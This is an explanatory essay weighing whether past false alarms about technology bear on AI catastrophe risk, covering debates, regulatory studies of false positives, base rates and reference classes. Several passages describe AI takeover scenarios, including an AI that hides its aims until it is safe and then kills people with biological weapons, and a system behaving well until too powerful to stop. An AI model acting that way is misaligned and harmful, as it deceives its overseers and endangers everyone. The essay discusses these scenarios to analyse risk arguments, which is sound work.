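# Whether past false alarms about technology bear on the risk of an AI catastrophe

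## What is the argument from past false alarms?

People have warned for centuries that new technologies would ruin health, morals, employment or civilisation. Many of those warnings were false alarms, meaning that the harm did not occur and would not have occurred even without precautions. Some scientists, investors and commentators argue that since past warnings about technology were mostly wrong, warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe are probably wrong too. This is called the argument from false alarms. Some of its appeal is that anyone can make it without knowing how an AI system works.

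The argument resurfaced in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces its return to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI, a previous employer, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend (alignment science), then gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. Replies appealing to history followed within days. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) attributed the alarm to a mixture of end-times hysteria and Luddism.

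### How its defenders put it

At a public Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, four scientists argued over whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark said that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell disagreed. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award, listed earlier fears about technology. He said that Socrates opposed writing because he thought people would lose their memories, that the Catholic Church feared it would lose control of dogma because of printing, that the Ottoman Empire banned the printing press, and that critics of the railway claimed passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When Bengio objected that no earlier technology could design and produce improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years before.

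In a debate about AI x-risk, Mitchell argued that people have always been afraid of technology, according to von Wendt's paraphrase in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent of the audience, but the shift may be noise because the voting system failed and the organisers collected the second vote by email. LeCun has not changed his view since, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he sees "nothing qualitatively different" between this technological revolution and the previous ones.

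Two weeks before the debate, Andreessen (2023) made much the same case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He writes that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the Internet, has set off a moral panic, by which he means a social contagion that convinces people the new thing will destroy the world, or society, or both. His evidence is the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings with mistaken predictions. He also writes that commentators forecast mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. He grants that many new technologies led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

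In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the alarm about AI as the latest in a series of mistaken panics. He cites the *New Republic*, which announced an age of famine in 1964, before obesity became widespread. He also cites writers in the early 1970s who thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, though it now has eight billion. His other examples are peak oil and a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, which he contrasts with a figure of seven million deaths from Covid-19 over three years. Lewis takes it as settled that the AI warnings are false and asks only why people issue them. His answers include the lasting influence of the threat of nuclear war on popular culture, a loss of faith in democratic government, and competition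 for attention on the internet.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026) draws his cases from war in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. He begins after the First World War, when a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells later announced that the end of everything we call life was close at hand. The historian Arnold Toynbee doubted that the Second World War had been the climax of the series of wars, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war. Alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism. Mueller writes that as those fears subsided, the alarmists "were left with AI".

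### Premises and conclusion

Stripped of its examples, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Most past warnings that a new technology would do grave harm were false alarms.
2. The warning of an AI catastrophe is a warning of the same sort.
3. No evidence about AI makes this warning likelier to be true than the earlier ones.
4. So the warning of an AI catastrophe is probably a false alarm.

The premises make the conclusion likely but not certain, and how likely depends on numbers that the argument's defenders seldom give. Premise 2 puts AI into a reference class, the set of past cases with which one groups a new case to estimate its probability. Premise 1 states a base rate, the share of cases in the class that turned out a given way. If 95 of 100 past warnings were false alarms, someone who knew nothing else about the next warning would give it a 5 percent chance of being genuine. A different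 class, say one made up only of weapons, would have a different rate. The rate will also mislead if there is a selection effect, which occurs when the way we come to notice cases depends on how they turned out. The critic Alan Jacobs suspected one in his notes on Andreessen's essay, where he asked why the Pessimists Archive leaves out people who predicted bad outcomes correctly.

People rarely state premise 3, although LeCun and Andreessen both argue hard for it. Andreessen thinks that a machine without an evolutionary history has no goals, and so no wish to kill anyone. LeCun expects engineers to build AI with no drive to dominate. If these arguments are good, the history of false alarms adds little to them, but if they are bad, that history is the only support left. The reader then has to decide how much the mistakes of people who had never seen such a machine can prove about it.

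The argument's conclusion is also closer to the warnings than the tone on either side suggests. A person who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10 percent already thinks that extinction will probably not happen. Mueller jokes that if we are still here in ten years, the alarmists can say they were 90 percent right. He has a point, since one quiet decade could hardly refute such a forecast. But Mueller's side has a problem too, because "probably a false alarm" does not contradict the forecast either. To dismiss the warning altogether, a sceptic has to put the chance far below 5 percent. LeCun did so at the Munk Debate, where he likened the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, by von Wendt's account. Even a list of a thousand past alarms could not yield a number that small, so it has to come from LeCun's views about AI itself.

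### Three versions of the argument

Defenders tend to run together three claims about the past. They rest on different evidence and would prove different things.

**The public overestimates new risks.** On this view, which underlies the stories about trains and electric light, ordinary people, newspapers and established institutions react to unfamiliar things with alarm, and they are doing so again. If so, public alarm is poor evidence of danger, because it would have come whether or not the danger was real, but this doesn't show that the danger is small. Similarly, someone who learns that a smoke detector goes off whenever bread is toasted should ignore it, but still doesn't know whether the house is on fire. Andreessen's concession that a panic may contain a legitimate concern fits this reading, though his title makes a much stronger claim.

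**Builders judge risks better than outsiders.** Builders are the people and organisations that develop a technology, and outsiders include critics, regulators and commentators. LeCun gave this version of the argument in an interview with The Hub, recorded before the debate. He said that making AI safe is an engineering problem like making turbojets safe, and that demanding a solution now is like demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had designed one. He expects builders to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment where they can switch them off, and gradually make them smarter. If builders cannot make such systems safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". His precedents are the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which he says engineers gave up because of radiation and the spread of nuclear material.

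These precedents differ from the railway stories. Nuclear cars were dangerous, and builders heeded the warning in time. LeCun is therefore assuming both that builders can tell a real hazard from an imaginary one and that they will act on what they find. But he does not trust every builder. In 2026 he told Axios to ignore the chief executives of AI companies, who he said have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. Hubinger and others inside the companies are now among those giving the warning, so anyone who defers to builders has to specify which ones.

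**Predictions of the end of civilisation always fail.** This version of the argument counts only the largest claims. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a typical list: nuclear war, toxic pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming were each expected to finish us, and now AI is. This version comes closest to the feared event, and it allows no exceptions, which a confident dismissal needs. Its obvious weakness is that if one of these predictions had come true, nobody could have compiled the list.

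Defenders of the argument concede points that a list of false alarms leaves out. Lewis holds that nuclear weapons are the only technology so far to have posed an existential risk, and that dismantling arsenals has reduced it. Mueller cites with approval a newspaper editorial's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why nuclear war has not happened, at least some warnings of it were not strictly false alarms, because it might well have happened without the precautions. Mueller can still take comfort in how people responded to the danger, but that gives nobody a reason to respond less.

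### Bounded harms and one-shot catastrophes

Apart from the wars, most of the cases on these lists concern bounded harm, meaning damage that is limited in extent, that people can observe when it occurs, and that leaves them able to correct the cause. For example, when a faulty jet engine causes a crash, investigators recover the parts and find the crack, and the manufacturer changes the design. The crash is terrible for those on board, but it makes later flights safer. LeCun is confident in turbojets because this process has been repeated over decades.

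A one-shot catastrophe is a global disaster so severe that nobody could learn from it and try again. If a large asteroid killed everyone on Earth, for example, nobody would be left to build a better telescope. A disaster could also meet the definition without killing everyone. Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed the debaters for The Hub, explained existential risk as either the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it could not return to its earlier course. A nuclear war on the scale Lewis describes, with hundreds of millions dead and entire economies in ruins, might qualify, depending on what the survivors could rebuild.

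The feared AI catastrophe is of the one-shot kind, and people who warn of it have two main routes in mind. One is loss of control over very capable AI systems. Tegmark, in the same set of interviews, compared it to people cutting down a rainforest for money and driving its species extinct as a by-product, in that the system pursues a goal that does not match ours and we are in the way. He said control could also slip away gradually, if companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that do not. The other route is misuse on a global scale, in which the AI perfectly obeys an owner who wants to kill as many people as possible. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a detailed picture of sudden loss of control from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI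 waits until its aims appear safe, delivers cures and wealth, and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker, a sceptic, finds this hard to believe; Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast, has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Many AI researchers take the possibility seriously too. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers by Grace and colleagues. Most were academics who did not work for a company, and over half of those surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

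### What would have to be true for the record to transfer

Transfer is the extent to which a record on one kind of question is evidence about another kind. A forecaster's record on rain is decent evidence about her forecasts of snow, but no evidence about forecasts of earthquakes. The record of past alarms must be sound before anyone applies it to AI. Whoever compiled it must have gathered the warnings without regard to how they turned out, and counted a warning as false only if the predicted harm would not have happened even without precautions.

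For the argument to hold, the old errors must also share a cause that is at work in the warnings about AI. Such a cause is hard to identify. The railway's critics misjudged the human body. The famine forecasters underestimated what farmers could grow, and Morgenthau, if Mueller is right, underestimated how stable relations between states could be. Someone who worries about AI need not be making any of these mistakes. Andreessen proposes irrational fear as the common cause. That may well explain a newspaper scare about electric lighting, but it less obviously explains a researcher's estimate about systems that the researcher helps to build.

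People found out that the alarms about trains were false by riding them without suffocating. For AI to resemble trains in this respect, its serious failures would have to appear early and on a small scale, while people could still see them and switch the system off. LeCun believes this will happen. The comparison would fail if a system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, however many harmless machines had come before it.

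Those who rely on the judgement of builders must assume that builders can also be relied on with AI. Builders have mostly had to judge whether a machine would do what they designed it to do. With AI, they would have to judge what a machine more capable than themselves will do once it can act on its own. They would also have to be willing to stop before the answer was obvious to everyone, even with competitors close behind.

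## How good is the record of dismissing warnings?

Defenders of the argument from false alarms usually support its first premise with a list of examples. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) call the concern about generative AI a familiar "tech panic" and advise policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at it until the hysteria has passed. Whether a list of earlier panics supports this advice depends on how its compilers chose the examples.

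### Lists compiled in hindsight

The best-known list is the Pessimists Archive, the website of old newspaper clippings that Andreessen relies on. Steven Pinker has called it "invaluable" for putting today's panics in perspective. The AI researcher Andrew Ng also recommends it, writing that it documents "the alarm over many beneficial innovations", such as electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. Ng means this as praise, but he is also describing the selection effect Alan Jacobs suspected. If people collect only the alarms over innovations that turned out well, every alarm in the collection will look foolish, even if many others were justified.

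Lists of foolish panics leave out the warnings about tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, because those warnings were right. Herbert Needleman and David Gee recount the history of leaded petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). At a one-day "trial" of the new fuel in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that the lead in it was likely to damage health. Companies sold it anyway, although an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts judged it cleaner. For several decades, almost all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists finally showed that people were carrying hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution.

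Someone judging the 1925 warning in 1950 could easily have called it a false alarm. Slow harms go unnoticed for years, so how many warnings appear on a list of false alarms depends partly on when someone compiles it.

The European Environment Agency's collection, by contrast, consists mostly of false negatives, as its editors acknowledge. In these cases, somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. A reader who knew history only from its two volumes would think that warnings are nearly always right. Neither this collection nor the Pessimists Archive can supply a base rate, because both sets of editors knew how each story ended before including it.

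### The coffee example

LeCun has also compared fears of AI to old fears about coffee, as the online essayist algon33 recalls in *The Doomers Were Right* (October 2025). The essay leaves the logic of the comparison to Scott Alexander, who criticised it in 2024. The logic is weak because everyone already knows that people have sometimes worried about harmless things, so one more example changes nothing. An example drawn at random from all past warnings would count for a little, but people who mention coffee in a debate about AI chose it to support their point.

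Answering the false alarm about coffee with the dismissed warnings about leaded petrol also refutes only the claim that warnings are always wrong, which hardly anyone believes. A general rule would need evidence of whether needless alarm or neglected danger is more common, and trading anecdotes can't provide that.

algon33 tries something different, which is to take the sceptics' favourite examples and argue that the warnings were largely right. Coffee houses did breed revolutionaries. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did weaken the habit of memorising long poems. Television and the internet, the essay adds, have destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It concedes that the people who gave these warnings exaggerated. Someone who might have predicted that coffee shops would foment rebellion predicted instead that they would destroy society. It also concedes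 that the innovations brought great benefits and were worth having on the whole.

This essay also selects its cases. Borrowing them from opponents is fairer than choosing freely, but the essay omits the prediction that train passengers would suffocate, and the essayist adds some cases, such as the rise in divorce after divorce became easier. The essay gives no evidence for its claim about reading. If a warning counts as right whenever something milder of the same kind happens, very few warnings can turn out wrong.

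Even so, the essay shows why old warnings are hard to score as simply true or false. They usually combined a prediction, such as that weavers would lose their work, with a verdict, such as that the machines would ruin the country. Many people got the prediction right and the verdict wrong, so a scorer has to choose which one to grade. A warning of human extinction would not pose this problem, because nobody would be left to enjoy any compensating benefits.

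### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most careful attempt to count cases rather than rely on anecdotes comes from health and environmental regulation. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examines the common complaint that the precautionary principle, the policy of acting against a suspected danger before the proof is complete, leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner returned to the subject in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report. While preparing an earlier volume, the agency's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

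The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a handful of books. They checked each one against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there was no such review, they used national agencies, or failing that, scientific journals.

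A case had to meet two conditions to count as what they call a regulatory false positive. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for instance with a ban or a warning label. Ordering more research was not enough. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change scale from which the phrase comes, it means 67 to 95 percent. The 88 cases in their list divide as follows.

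| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four false positives was the American swine flu programme of 1976. A new influenza strain, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. About 40 million of the 200 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, but Hansen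 and Tickner doubt that the decision was an overreaction, because scientists at the time knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic.

The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now agree that it does not have this effect in humans. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill pests and bacteria. American regulators withdrew their approval of it for bacon in 1968 because of worrying animal studies, and were slow to approve other uses even as evidence of safety accumulated. The remaining case is the southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. The Department of Agriculture expected it to destroy much of the 1971 harvest and arranged for extra planting. The blight returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.

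So two of the four concern natural diseases, and only saccharin and irradiation are false alarms about a technology.

The number of false alarms is small partly because the definition counts only those that led to regulation. Researchers once reported a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer that later work did not support, but the count leaves this case out because nobody regulated coffee. It leaves out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism for the same reason. Large studies found no association, and ten of the original article's twelve authors withdrew their support for its findings, but health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine throughout. These omissions make sense in a study of excessive regulation, but anyone who wants to know whether warnings come true should count both cases as false alarms. The eleven unregulated alarms were not all false,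 however, since they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

The other categories also involve disagreements about what to grade. A 1996 federal assessment of acid rain found no known harm to most forests, but it found that pollution had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high elevations in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this a real risk, though a prediction that forests would die nationwide would have been wrong. Scientists had also found that nitrites, used as preservatives, can form carcinogens in the body, but a ban would have exposed people to botulism. The government made producers use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the reaction. Warnings that people heed are always hard to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, such as how many cancers the old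 recipe would have caused.

If all eleven unregulated alarms were false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15 of the 88 cases. If research eventually cleared the 32 undecided cases as well, the number would reach 47, or just over half. The headline figure of four is therefore close to the lowest number these cases allow.

### Cox's objection

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox calls it an excellent idea to measure how often people take precautions against harmless things, but argues that the researchers labelled highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. Regulators often use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to be on the safe side, and according to Cox, the researchers treated these as true values. For example, they took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared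 risks of dioxin were real. They also treated ambiguous statistical associations as known causes, and in one case cited a company's contamination of its own product as a reason for calling a risk real. Cox writes that such criteria can classify even non-existent risks as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

This objection doesn't apply to some of the 28 "real risks". Few scientists dispute the destruction of the ozone layer or the link between passive smoking and lung cancer. Others, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), look much more doubtful. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that the main finding would hold with so many cases. A rough calculation partly supports them. If Cox were right about half of the 28, and all of those belonged among the false positives, there would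 be 18 false positives, still only about a fifth of the 88 cases.

The standard of proof matters more than any single case. The chapter counts a warning as false only if scientists are confident that there is no harm, which they seldom are. When it appeared, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed just one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". People who compile lists of past panics instead treat an unproven harm as nonexistent. This difference explains much of the disagreement over how often past warnings were false.

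Hansen and Tickner also attribute the shortage of genuine false positives to some companies and think tanks complaining of over-regulation as a deliberate strategy. That may be true, and it would explain why so many of the complaints fail, but it doesn't answer Cox's question about whether the researchers graded the complaints correctly.

Even with perfect grading, the 88 cases would not test the argument from false alarms, because they are a sample of warnings that someone had called false. Similarly, checking every decision that angry fans dispute would show how often the fans are right, but not how often the referee errs. The study shows that critics of regulation have often dismissed warnings as false alarms too soon, but it doesn't measure what share of all warnings are true.

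Hansen and Tickner go beyond their evidence when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their false negatives come largely from volumes whose editors looked for neglected warnings. The study also does not record what the builders of each technology thought at the time, so it cannot test whether builders judge risks better than outsiders.

### A list drawn up before the verdicts were in

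Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a fair sample. Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, asks how people can tell, when a warning is new, how seriously to take it. He took 31 public controversies of the years 1948 to 1971 from a book that Edward Lawless had published in 1977, and judged them with another generation of evidence. Lawless had chosen his cases when the science on many of them was still unsettled, so the eventual outcome could not have influenced his choice as much as it influences a collector of funny clippings. The cases include thalidomide, asbestos and DDT as well as MSG and the sweetener cyclamate, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*

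Mazur found that 18 of the 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, J. W. Anderson's review of the book in Resources. If that false-alarm rate of 42 percent held for warnings in general, the first premise of the argument from false alarms would be wrong. But with only 31 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths. The cases are also all health scares that grew into public controversies. A collection that included every complaint about bicycles and railways would contain a larger share of false alarms. Which rate applies to AI depends on whether warnings about AI belong with the health controversies or with this broader set of complaints.

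Mazur also looked for early signs that separate the valid warnings from the others. Valid ones came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They also tended to appear when the news was not already full of other health threats. Warnings that received a lot of publicity, or that journalists or their sources had hyped, were as likely to be valid as the rest. If Mazur is right, heavy news coverage is no reason to either dismiss a warning or believe it.

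These are rough rules at best. Anderson points out that the campaign against DDT broke the first two. Rachel Carson, who made the pesticide notorious, wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her readers remembered recent alarms over thalidomide and cranberries treated with a herbicide.

Mazur's work and the European study cover several of the same warnings but judge them differently. Anderson describes the cranberry alarm as false, while Hansen and Tickner consider it undecided. They took MSG from Mazur's book as an alleged false alarm and reclassified it as a real risk. According to the publisher's description of the book, research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, but Hansen and Tickner also consider electromagnetic fields undecided. When careful people classify the same warnings so differently, any percentage of false alarms depends partly on the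 criteria they used.

### A good score without skill

Suppose the sceptics are right about the base rate, and only 10 of every 100 warnings about technology are true. A builder who has usually been right to dismiss warnings is still not necessarily a good judge of them.

A builder who dismisses all 100 warnings without reading them is right 90 times. That is an impressive record, but the dismissals carry no information, because the chance that a given warning is true is 10 percent both before and after the builder dismisses it. algon33 repeats a joke that a rock with "new tech is always good" written on it would make a passable thought leader, and the rock would have the same score as this builder.

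A second builder reads the warnings and dismisses 85 of the 90 false ones, but also 4 of the 10 true ones. This builder is right about 91 of the 100 warnings, so the score has barely changed, but the builder's opinion is informative. Of the 89 warnings the builder dismissed, 4 were true, so a dismissed warning has about a 4.5 percent chance of being true, compared with 10 percent for all the warnings. Of the 11 the builder took seriously, 6 were true, or about 55 percent.

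The value of the opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The second builder dismisses 40 percent of true warnings and about 94 percent of false ones, which gives a ratio of about 0.42. The first builder dismisses every warning, so the ratio is 1 and a dismissal doesn't change the odds.

A third, more cautious builder could do worse on the score and be more useful still.

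| Builder | False warnings dismissed (of 90) | True warnings dismissed (of 10) | Right (of 100) | Chance of harm after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Selective | 85 | 4 | 91 | about 4.5% |
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 80 | 0% |

The cautious builder is right only 80 times, and taking the 20 false warnings seriously might be expensive. But in this invented example, nobody who relied on that builder's reassurance would come to harm. Ranking the three by score would put the most reassuring record last.

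Short careers make the problem worse. Over five warnings, the builder who dismisses everything has a 59 percent chance of a flawless record, compared with 62 percent for the selective builder and 33 percent for the cautious one. A company that promoted people for never having been wrong would struggle to tell the first two apart and would tend to pass over the third. After some years, its senior staff might include many people who reassure by habit, and their agreement would mislead outsiders. Ten experts who agree that a machine is safe provide strong evidence if each has examined it, but if they are all applying the rule that such worries always come to nothing, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the rule itself. An outsider who had already allowed for the base rate of false alarms would be counting it twice.

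The three builders in the table differ most in how they treat the ten true warnings, and a list of false alarms contains no true warnings. Without cases like leaded petrol and asbestos, such a list can't show whether a builder who was right about electric light was any good at judging danger or simply dismissed every warning and happened to be right about that one. None of this implies that real builders dismiss warnings blindly.

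### What a fair dataset would record

Some people who worry about AI have asked for a dataset of past warnings about technology. They particularly want to know whether the people who gave each warning were also building the technology. The dataset would be useful to either side only if its makers chose the warnings without looking at the outcomes, for instance by taking every warning in certain newspapers, journals and official hearings over a fixed span of years. They would record the harm each person predicted, including its size and date, so that nobody could later shrink the prediction to fit events or inflate it to make it absurd.

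For each warning, the dataset would also need to include what the builders replied at the time, how confident they were, and whether they stood to lose money if the warning was right. It would need to include how good the reasons for the warning looked to competent contemporaries, since a physician's measurements should count for more than a columnist's hunch. It would also have to include any precautions that people took, and allow outcomes to be marked "undecided". Ideally the people who judged the outcomes would not know who had said what, and others would repeat the exercise some decades later, when cases like leaded petrol had come to light. Harms that nobody predicted belong in the dataset too, since a list of warnings would leave them out. When methylmercury from a chemical factory poisoned people around Minamata Bay in Japan, experts at first missed the damage to unborn children because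 doctors agreed that the poison could not cross the placenta.

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a dataset that meets this description. AI Impacts, a research group, has a table of warning signs from industries such as nuclear power, fossil fuels and genetically modified crops. It lists each event's date, place, amount of harm and relevance to the problem that activists were trying to address, but not whether the activists turned out to be right. Mazur gives verdicts on 31 cases, but all of them concern health. Hansen and his colleagues cover a wider range of topics, but they started from accusations of false alarm. None of these collections compares the builders' replies with the outcomes, so the claim that builders have usually been right to dismiss warnings rests on examples that people chose because the builders were right.

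## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Even if someone compiled a fair dataset of past warnings, with the builders' replies and the outcomes, a reader who wanted a probability for an AI catastrophe would still have to decide which cases to count. Disasters would make up a tiny share of all the cases, which include bicycles and railways, but might make up a much larger share of those involving weapons. Both figures could be accurate, so checking their accuracy wouldn't show which one to use for AI.

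### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. For example, an insurer could group a sixty-year-old woman who smokes but also swims every morning with women of sixty, with smokers or with swimmers. Each group has its own death rate, and the insurer cannot tell from the rates alone which one to use.

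Narrowing the class makes it fit her better but leaves less data, and the only class that fits her perfectly contains no one else. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach therefore advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which an insurer with millions of customers can do.

The advice is hard to follow with AI. The feared system belongs to the class of machines more capable than people, and there is no record of how such machines behave once they can act without human control. Any data has to come from a broader class. One option is machines in general, nearly all of which have been harmless to civilisation. Another is beings more capable than their neighbours, and those neighbours have often fared badly.

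Hájek argues that the problem affects versions of subjectivism, which defines probability as a person's degree of belief, and of other rivals to frequentism. Many philosophers have treated it as a difficulty only for frequentists, who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster who reports a hunch of 5 percent has not picked a class, but she has not given anyone else a reason to share the hunch either. If she defends it by citing past cases, she has to choose which ones. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional on a description, so that the smokers' rate and the swimmers' rate no longer contradict each other. He accepts that this leaves open which description to act on, and the insurer still has to choose one to set a premium.

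### Laplace's rule of succession

Once the reader has settled on a class, there may be no catastrophes in it. The plain frequency is then zero, but a few harmless cases cannot show that harm is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a standard remedy in the eighteenth century, the rule of succession. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next case is

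(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the record, one with the outcome and one without. Laplace started by assuming that every underlying rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. Each harmless case then makes the high rates less likely. A rate of 50 percent would produce three harmless cases in a row only one time in eight, while a rate of 1 percent would produce them 97 times in 100. The formula gives the average of all the rates, weighted by how well each fits the record.

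With no catastrophes in 10,000 past cases, the estimated chance of one in the next case is about 0.01 percent. With none in 100 it is about 1 percent, with none in three it is 20 percent, and with no past cases at all it is 50 percent. The 20 percent is high because three harmless cases are too few to lower the estimate very far from 50 percent, not because anyone has found danger.

The table applies the rule to four classes that people have proposed for AI. No agreed list of technologies or prophecies exists, so the counts are only illustrative. In the last row, "catastrophe" means that the less capable group died out.

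| Class | Catastrophes | Cases | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies in general | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Predictions of the end of civilisation | 0 | 100 | 1% |
| Technologies able to kill on a global scale | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| Other human species that met *Homo sapiens* | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The highest estimate is 7,500 times the lowest, although every row uses the same formula. Changing the formula usually affects the estimates far less. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative to Laplace's starting point, gives 12.5 percent for the three dangerous technologies and 0.005 percent for the 10,000 ordinary ones.

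One change to the starting point does make a large difference. Suppose someone begins with even odds that the whole class is harmless by nature, and applies Laplace's assumption only to the other half. The chance that the next case is ruinous is then 4 percent after three harmless cases, and one in 100 million after 10,000. The second figure would justify almost no worry. But it comes largely from starting with even odds that nothing in the class can be ruinous, which also makes the choice of class matter even more.

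The rule also requires that every case, including the next one, have the same unknown chance of catastrophe, and that the outcome of one case not affect another. The record must include any catastrophes that occurred, which is a problem if a catastrophe would have left nobody to keep records.

### Ordinary technologies and failed prophecies

LeCun and Andreessen put AI in the broadest class, with trains and electric light. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend that choice more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them each take time. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They think the usual idea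 of superintelligence is incoherent.

If they are right, AI does belong in the same class as electricity. But they put it there by arguing about how AI will work and spread, so a reader who doubts those arguments has no reason to accept the classification. The count of past inventions adds little for anyone who already accepts the arguments.

The count is also easy to inflate. Even a badly designed elevator could not have ended civilisation, so the safety of elevators is no evidence about machines that might. Adding 90,000 kitchen gadgets to the 10,000 technologies would cut the estimate to a tenth without adding any evidence about AI. The rule requires every case to have the same chance of catastrophe, which is plainly not true here.

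Failed predictions of the end of civilisation, such as those Mueller collects, seem closer to what people fear from AI. But these predictions are grouped by what they claim, and people make such claims for very different reasons. In a passage in *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on how to answer people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, Will Petillo separates religious predictions from those backed by many relevant experts. He writes that the great majority are religious. From memory, he lists four with expert backing: Malthusian famine, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He judges the first false and the other three real dangers that people averted, or have so far averted, by acting on the warnings.

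Petillo counts three of four expert warnings as sound, so Laplace's rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next one will be. If a warning counts only when the predicted doom arrived, the score is zero of four and the rule gives 17 percent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a success, and also on which cases are included. The ozone hole was arguably not a threat to human existence, and adding peak oil, which also had expert backers, would lower the 67 percent to 57. Petillo's distinction between expert and other warnings still has some merit, because a geophysicist's measurements and a preacher's reading of scripture fail for different reasons.

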